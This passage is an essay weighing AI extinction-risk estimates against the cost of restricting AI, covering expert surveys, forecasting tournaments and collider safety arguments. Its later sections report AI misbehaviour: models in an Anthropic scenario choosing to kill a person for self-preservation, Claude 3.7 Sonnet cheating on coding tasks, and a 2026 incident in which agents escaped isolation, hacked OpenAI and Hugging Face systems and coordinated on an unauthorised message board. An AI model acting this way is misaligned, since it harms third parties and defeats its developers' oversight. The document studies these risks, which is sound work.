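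The reduction in risk from a single policy may be tiny even when the risk is not. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such problems to voting in an election, which few people regard as fanatical although one vote hardly ever decides the result. The comparison is reasonable for cheap measures. The AI safety spending that Shulman and Thornley propose would have to lower the risk by three in a million to break even, counting only the benefit to people alive today. But if a restriction costs 2% of GDP for ten years and lowers the risk by one in a billion, its cost is more than a million times its benefit to people alive today. It passes a cost-benefit test only if we add something like Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, and its supporters are then asking people to pay for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, as the mugger does in Pascal's mugging.

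Voters also know that voting for a candidate doesn't help the opponent, whereas a restriction on AI might raise the total risk of extinction instead of lowering it. Suppose it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the restriction saves 200 billion lives on average. If the two probabilities are swapped, it loses 200 billion lives on average.

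## Surveys and forecasts of the probability of extinction

The break-even test needs a value for p, and the published values come from asking people what they think. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on making AI safe at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Other specialists disagree by enormous margins. As Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the probability effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is the field's nickname for p.)

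### What AI researchers answer

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its main question, which has no time limit, is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that respondents get different versions at random, including one about a failure to control advanced AI and another that covers only the next 100 years.

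Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the October 2023 wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received responses from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. The median answer was 5% for the main question and the 100-year version, and 10% for the version about control. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. This is the survey that Jones cited.

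AI Impacts published the next wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, though it had collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the details. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the main question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

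Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines about the 2023 survey said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the survey question also covered humans permanently losing control of their future. People might survive that outcome, so we can't multiply the whole probability by the value of a statistical life.

The low response rate is also a problem. Roughly 760 people, under 4% of those invited, gave an answer of 10% or more, and we don't know what the people who didn't respond would have said. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 wave for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But such a check can only compare traits the surveyors already know, which don't include how much each person worries about extinction. The new sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies,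 which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

Even among those who answered, there was little agreement. A quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Because the answers vary so widely, it matters how we combine them. If we think each respondent is equally likely to be right, we should use the mean, 18%, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of extinction. The median is less sensitive to a few people who answer 90% or 100%. A government could therefore nearly double its estimate of the risk by switching from the median to the mean, without learning anything new about AI.

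### Experts and superforecasters

Knowing how AI systems work doesn't make AI researchers good at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on AI and other threats and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political and economic events. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

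Forecasts on Metaculus, an open forecasting website, are close to those of the tournament's experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

The tournament gave participants months to change each other's minds. They forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for persuasive explanations, but the two groups hardly converged. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that after eight weeks, the worried group's median forecast for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

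The two groups disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and wanted strong evidence before moving far from a very low probability. The worried group started from the idea that people may not be able to control something much more capable than themselves. Selection probably matters too, because people who already fear a technology are more likely to become experts on its dangers. More of the tournament's experts than its superforecasters had been to meetings of the effective altruism movement, which gives extinction risks high priority.

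Familiarity with AI safety might also explain some of the disagreement. Field found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least worried. This may mean that the arguments for concern are convincing once people hear them, but it could equally mean that people who find them unconvincing stop reading about them.

### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

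Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI reached that level in July 2025. Across all subjects combined, however, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that neither group was more accurate. It also found no systematic link between accuracy on the short-term questions and concern about extinction.

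By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the general public 2037. When the survey opened in April, the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate took a human expert 1.5 hours. The experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months.

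Newer evidence points to faster AI development. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the research group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important data.

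### Risk at different speeds

The speed of AI progress matters for p because forecasters think fast progress is much more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This covers much more than extinction. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

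| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Anyone who accepts these figures and now expects faster progress should also expect a higher risk. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, in an earlier wave, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, though a commenter disputes that the question asked for this probability. If we count every other case as slow progress, the risk by 2100 is about 3.8%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% raises the risk to 6.8%.

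The table also seems to offer an expert forecast of Δp, which is rarer. The risk of catastrophe by 2050 is four percentage points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress. Since the catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of death falls by at least 0.4 points. The restriction that costs 2% of GDP for ten years has to lower that risk by only 0.17 points to justify its cost.

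This reading assumes that a government can produce the slow scenario by restricting AI. If progress is slow because powerful AI is hard to build, it will probably still be hard in 2035 and the risk will stay low. But if a restriction is what slows progress, the danger may return as soon as the restriction ends. The four points therefore overstate the effect of a temporary restriction, perhaps by a lot. Rapid progress would also bring benefits that slow progress would not, and the institute plans to ask its panel about those next.

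*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to addressing policy. In it, 272 experts estimated how bad various AI harms would be over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the result as a 10% chance of catastrophe without more safeguards. But "catastrophe" here means over a million deaths (one eight-thousandth of humanity) or more than $100 billion in losses.

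### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they examine the ways to justify a probability and conclude that none works for extinction from AI.

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because it has records of millions of similar drivers. There are no comparable records for AI, since as far as we know no species has ever built a machine more intelligent than itself. A good theory can sometimes replace records. Astronomers, for example, can calculate from an asteroid's orbit whether it will hit the Earth. But there is no accepted theory for calculating whether a superintelligent system would kill people.

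That leaves personal judgement, which we could trust if the forecasters had a good record. But a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters, because overestimating the probability of such disasters a hundredfold has almost no effect on a forecaster's score. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose real chance is 0.01%. Probably none will happen, but there would be a 37% chance of that even if 1% were correct, so the result doesn't expose the mistake. Rejecting the 1% figure at the usual 5% significance level would take about 300 such questions without a single disaster.

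The AI Impacts surveys provide some support for this criticism. In the latest wave, the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098. Those two events should come at about the same time. If a change in wording moves the answer by 56 years, it is hard to trust the same people to distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from a 10% risk.

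*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty is more basic. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, so there is no complete set of events to which we could assign probabilities. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it.

Others object to how people use the figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. In the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, which was also Andreessen's complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons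 they can examine, and better reasons when the policy is expensive. By that standard, some experts' feeling that the risk is 10% is a poor reason for a restriction that costs each person $1,700 a year.

### Why some estimate is hard to avoid

But acting as if p were zero also relies on an estimate, and a far more confident one than the superforecasters'. A government that rejects the 2% restriction because it would save too few lives is implicitly judging that Δp is below 0.17 percentage points. If it rejects $10 billion of safety research for the same reason, it is implicitly judging that the research would lower the risk by less than three in a million.

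I find this persuasive against anyone who treats the lack of a reliable number as proof of safety.

 

But Narayanan and Kapoor don't do that. They claim that the evidence is too weak to justify an expensive policy, and the reply doesn't provide better evidence. It shows that every decision implies a limit on Δp, but not whether the true value is above or below that limit.

Governments sometimes have to plan for events without precedent. Carpenter and colleagues describe how the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. They propose a similar exercise for AI, in which one team would write detailed disaster scenarios and independent insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and the damage. They expect this to reduce both excessive pessimism and complacency, because a vague fear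 has to be turned into a specific chain of events. However, the insurers in the Atlanta exercise only had to estimate losses, while the underwriters for AI would also have to estimate the probability, which is harder.

The unreliability of these estimates matters more for expensive measures. Cheap research can pass the test at a very low p, so the government needs to know whether the superforecasters or the experts are right only when it is considering an expensive restriction.

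### From a century to a decade

Most of these forecasts run to 2100 or cover a century, while the restriction in the worked example lasts ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over N years becomes

1 − (1 − P)^(10/N)

over ten years. A 10% risk over 100 years is then 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05% per decade. The next table applies this to four estimates and shows how much of the decade's risk each measure must remove to break even, at $10 million per life. It treats the AI Impacts median as a 100-year risk of death, which is generous to restriction. The testing rules are a made-up case that costs 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years. The last column is the one-year delay to medicine that would have prevented half of all deaths.

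| Estimate | Risk per decade | $10 billion of safety research | Testing rules | Restriction at 2% of GDP | One-year delay to medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.6% | 17% | more than all of it | more than all of it |
| Middle: tournament's AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 0.08% | 2% | 44% | nearly all of it |
| High: AI Impacts median, 10% | 1.05% | 0.03% | 0.8% | 16% | 37% |
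| Highest: Hubinger, 10% in a decade | 10% | 0.003% | 0.09% | 1.7% | 4% |

On the low estimate, the research is justified, and so are the testing rules if they are quite effective, but the expensive restriction is not. On the middle estimate, that restriction would have to remove almost half of the danger to be justified, which would be hard for a measure that other countries might not copy. On Hubinger's estimate, nearly any restriction that works at all is justified, as long as it doesn't create other dangers.

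Spreading the risk evenly may understate the risk over the next decade. The panel's figures for rapid progress imply a risk of about 2.1% over the next ten years, compared with 1.4% if we spread its 10% evenly to 2100. People who expect superintelligence within a few years would put most of the risk in this decade.

A restriction might also keep people safer after it ends, if researchers use the time well. We should then compare the 0.17 points with the risk over the whole period, and the restriction has to remove only about 6% of the tournament experts' 3%. (This is a little too favourable if we count only people alive today, because many of them will have died of other causes before the later risks arrive.)

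A forecast may also be lower than the p that the calculation needs because, as a reader's comment under Hanania's article points out, optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will restrict AI. The panel's median expert does see a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If forecasters expect restrictions to work, we can't use their low estimates to argue that restrictions are unnecessary.

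### What the public says about slowing down

In some polls, Americans sound more alarmed about AI than experts do. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled in October 2025 said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a number, they gave only a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. The samples differ, but it seems unlikely that most people expect AI to destroy humanity while doubting that it will cause a much smaller disaster, so "somewhat likely" may express unease more than a probability.

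Support for slowing down is also high. NDTV cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development, and 65% said US companies should pace themselves even without an agreement with China. As reported, neither question mentioned any drawbacks. We don't know how many of the 83% would still agree if it cost each member of their household $1,700 a year, or if it delayed new medicines by a year. The 83% figure also combines support for regulation with support for slowing down, and someone could want safety tests without wanting slower progress.

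AI researchers were more divided when AI Impacts asked them separately about safety research and the pace of AI development. In the latest survey, 72% wanted more safety research. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a slower pace and 34% chose a faster one.

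## What safety assessments, experiments and incidents can show

Expert opinion matters more because nobody can measure the danger. The only decisive test of whether an AI system would kill everyone is to build it and see. Physicists faced the same problem with atomic bombs and particle colliders, and each time they went ahead after arguing on paper that a disaster would not happen.

### Setting fire to the air

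Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the planet.

A fusion reaction in the atmosphere dies out if the hot air loses energy as radiation faster than it gains energy from fusion. Three Manhattan Project scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, using assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

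They were not completely certain. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that they admitted the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and that they wanted more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Several bombs had already exploded when they wrote this.

The report gave no probability. But Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced that number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. With about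 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The next fears were about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Posner analysed, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics worried that a collision might create a black hole or make empty space collapse into a lower energy state. They also worried that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

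Physicists had theoretical reasons to dismiss all three, and they could also point to similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that more than 3 × 10²² of them have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision, about 100,000 times as many collisions as the LHC's whole programme would produce.

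This reasoning puts a very low upper limit on the probability that collisions at RHIC would make empty space collapse. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, cites an estimate of 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. None of them caused a collapse. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so the probability that it causes a collapse is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

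Black holes and strangelets are harder to rule out. A cosmic ray hits the Earth at great speed, so whatever it creates may fly straight through, while something created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answer that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and those stars still exist. Another group of physicists argued that dangerous strangelets created in space would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions that looked like supernovae. Because supernovae are rare, the group concluded that the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's ten years of operation was less than 2 in 100 million.

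Jaffe and colleagues explain how that limit could fail. If strangelets decay after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second, those created in space disappear before they reach a star, while one created on Earth might still have time to do harm. They consider this very unlikely, and base their case for safety on theory rather than on the limit.

The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can exist only on planets that have survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, tried to remove this bias by using facts such as the Earth's late formation. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years, and that colliders are at least 1,000 times less dangerous than nature, which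 limits collider risk to one in a trillion a year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply, argues that this reasoning contains a fundamental error and that cautious assumptions support a factor of 10, not 1,000.

### How small a risk is small enough?

Physicists described the limit of 2 in 100 million as safe. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got an expected loss of up to 120 lives. He argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit that Jaffe and colleagues calculated, 1 in 100,000, gives an expected loss of up to 60,000 lives. Any cost-benefit analysis of a risk to life requires this kind of multiplication, though the leader of CERN's safety panel called it "absurd".

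The paper that derived the supernova limit also states that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But the limit does not rule out a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, which over those 50 million decades would give about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

At $10 million per life, 120 deaths amount to a loss of $1.2 billion, three times the $400 million surplus that Posner expected from the collider. But Kent stresses that the risk of 2 in 100 million is an upper limit, not an estimate. The risk is zero if the accepted theory is right.

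Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British rules for nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing risks until they fall below one in a million a year. A nuclear waste accident might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to the deaths of 6 billion people gives a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²².

By this standard, even the superforecasters' estimate for AI is about 50 billion times too high. But the standard is far stricter than a cost-benefit test. At $10 million per life, a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year to 6 billion people is an expected loss of about $60 a year, which is too small to justify closing a billion-dollar laboratory. Kent concedes that counting the benefits of research might justify a higher limit. His standard would be reasonable only for a society that placed an enormous value on its descendants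 or considered a single huge loss much worse than the same number of separate deaths.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A physicist who calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has shown only that this is the chance if the calculation is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The total risk is then

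P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates only the first of these four probabilities. Suppose its estimate is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000:

- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 = about one in a billion
- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

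The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of error, so a more precise calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a coauthor of the LHC review, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure isn't a useful guide to the actual risk, because nobody can be confident enough in the argument behind it.

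A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%. Experts have also made large mistakes when lives were at stake. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

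The best safeguard against a flawed safety argument is to have several arguments. There are three for why black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Standard physics implies that they would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and Earth would have stopped and collected similar ones made by cosmic rays long ago without being destroyed. If they were also neutral, the survival of dense stars shows that they would be harmless. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of failing would all fail only once in a million cases. These three are not fully independent, though, because they rely on some of the same physics.

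The hardest number to estimate is the risk if a safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what this risk is for the LHC. We can ignore it for an act like dropping a pencil, because there is no known way for dropping one to destroy the world, and not dropping it is just as likely to. AI falls between these cases, because people have described ways it might kill everyone but disagree about whether they would work.

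The formula makes a large difference only to extreme estimates. Ord and colleagues note that an error term that doubles a risk of 0.001% raises a risk of 10% to only 10.001%. The formula also lowers estimates close to certainty. Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is then about 80%. The formula does little to resolve the dispute between people who say 1% and people who say 10%.

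### What tests of AI systems establish

Cosmic rays have long caused collisions like those in particle colliders, which is evidence that colliders are safe, but no natural process provides similar evidence about AI. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limits on the rate of catastrophes do not in general apply to disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology. Researchers can, however, test the weaker AI systems that exist now.

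A capability test records whether a system can complete a task, such as breaking into a computer network. A success shows that the system can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the same system might succeed with better tools or more attempts. These tests help show how soon AI could become dangerous, but a system that can break into a network may never try to unless someone asks.

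Alignment experiments examine what a system does when its instructions, its goals and its developers' wishes conflict. In a hypothetical scenario from Anthropic, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. This shows that safety training doesn't always prevent such choices. But the result can't be used to estimate how often models would make them in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenario to provoke them. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which could make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

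Some evidence comes from ordinary use. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. It pursued a measure of success instead of what its users wanted, though the harm was small.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models whose safeguards it had reduced, and the test led to a real attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also communicated through channels they had no permission to use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

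OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board they had set up without permission. According to OpenAI, the models' actions went against the goals of their assigned tasks.

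According to the news site CyberScoop, the behaviour had begun more than two months earlier, and OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

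One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can work together against their developer's restrictions without anyone telling them to. But it happened during a test of hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents aimed to harm people or could have resisted a shutdown.

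To see how much the incident should change an estimate of extinction, we can divide the argument into four links and give each a made-up probability:

1. Developers build AI powerful enough to threaten everyone: 50%.
2. If so, it pursues goals people did not want and works against their safeguards: 50%.
3. If so, people fail to stop it: 20%.
4. If so, everyone dies: 20%.

Multiplying the links' probabilities gives a 1% risk of extinction. The incident is most relevant to the second link. Raising that link's probability from 50% to 60% raises the total risk to 1.2%, and even certainty about it would raise the total only to 2%. The missed alarm is relevant to the third link. With the second link at 60%, raising the third from 20% to 30% brings the total to 1.8%. However, OpenAI's staff may respond better next time, in which case the third link should rise by less or even fall. The fourth link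 doesn't change, because no incident so far has tested whether AI could kill everyone.

The incident also suggests a way to lower the risk. A rule requiring OpenAI to stop the evaluation when the alarm sounded might have prevented the attack, and a rule like that would cost far less than 2% of GDP.

### The charge that nobody could disprove the risk

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) repeated Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis in more detail. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* was a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

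Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AI systems strange goals that developers can't predict, and that such systems will kill everyone once they become powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems is effectively unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely, if ever, catch it planning to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers train models to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour reveals little about a model's goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but not plausible without specific evidence.

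The comparison with colleagues is fair for present systems. However, we trust colleagues partly because we have long experience of people and know that no single person could take over the world. We have no experience of systems far more capable than ourselves. Friendly behaviour from weak systems is some evidence that more capable ones will be friendly, but both sides are guessing how strong that evidence is.

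Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans tastes, such as a love of ice cream, that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can shape only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every part of the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, whose values usually resemble those of the surrounding culture. Experiments can help settle this by testing how closely AI systems follow their training in new situations.

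Barnett and colleagues also argue that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating, is human rather than alien. This matters less than they suggest, because a system with ordinary human faults and far more power than humans have could still be very dangerous.

Calling a theory unfalsifiable can mean either that it is empty because it fits any possible observation, or that it makes a definite prediction nobody can safely test. The prediction that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would kill everyone has the second problem. It could be false, but if it is true, the people who tested it would not survive to report the result. The strongest complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares is that they are much more confident than such limited evidence can support.

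In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They don't take a side on whether it is true, but set out conditions that a model must meet to be informative about the arguments for it. These conditions raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the danger even if it is real. If so, we can infer little either way from the lack of scientific evidence for extinction, but a government would still lack evidence to justify an expensive restriction.

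### What each side predicts

The two views make some predictions that people can check before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

| Prediction | Who makes it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes produces behaviour that developers did not want | Both sides | Correct, from the program that paused Tetris to the attack on Hugging Face |
| AI systems work around safeguards that get in their way | Yudkowsky and Soares | Happened in July 2026, with reduced safeguards |
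| Successive models become easier to control | Barnett and colleagues | Correct from GPT-1 to GPT-5, by their account; the 2026 prototype is a counterexample |
| Problems appear early enough for developers to correct them | Barnett and colleagues | Mixed: OpenAI had weeks of warning but did not stop the test |
| Corrections that work on weak systems fail on much stronger ones | Yudkowsky and Soares | Untested |
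| Corrections keep working as systems become able to resist control | Barnett and colleagues | Untested |
| Superintelligent AI with the wrong goals kills everyone | Yudkowsky and Soares | No safe test exists |

The attack on Hugging Face fits both views, so it does little to show which is right about superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can point to agents that ignored what their developers wanted. Barnett and colleagues had written that AI would pass through a stage in which it could resist control in some circumstances but not others, giving people time to notice problems and correct them.

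### Forecasts of safety

The claim that AI will not kill everyone is no easier to test. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from London's death records, that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. Nobody can check a claim about the risk of extinction that way, whether the claimed risk is 10% or zero.

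Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence that AI is safe. Suppose we think the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1% or zero. If it is 1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving for ten years. After ten safe years, we should lower the probability that the risk is 1% only from 50% to about 47%. If the danger begins only when AI becomes superintelligent, the years before that don't test for it.

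People could test forecasts of the space shuttle's safety against its flight record. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), recounts that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. Nobody could settle a dispute about the risk of human extinction this way.

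Price argues that people who dismiss the risk from AI need stronger evidence than people who warn about it, because ignoring a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm. This is a good reason to investigate the risk, but a weaker one for an expensive restriction, because restricting AI over a false alarm would cost each American $17,000 over ten years and might delay medicines that save millions of lives.

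Developers do make some safety claims that others can test. One of these, that a system can't escape from an isolated network, failed in July 2026, so the chance that an AI developer's safety argument is wrong may be far higher than 1 in 1,000. Suppose it is 10%, and the risk of extinction if the argument is wrong is 1%. The formula then gives a total risk of at least 0.1%, however small the developer's own estimate is. The testing rules that cost 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years would be worthwhile if they removed 8.5% of that risk, but the restriction that costs 2% would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. The 1% is again a guess, and it is the number the two sides disagree about.

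Better investigations could make more of the claims testable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Developers could publish their answers as predictions before they train the next model. If OpenAI identified and removed the cause but later models still attacked other companies, that would count against Barnett and colleagues. It would count against Yudkowsky and Soares if the behaviour stopped and did not return as the models became more capable, unless they could show that the models had only learned to hide it.

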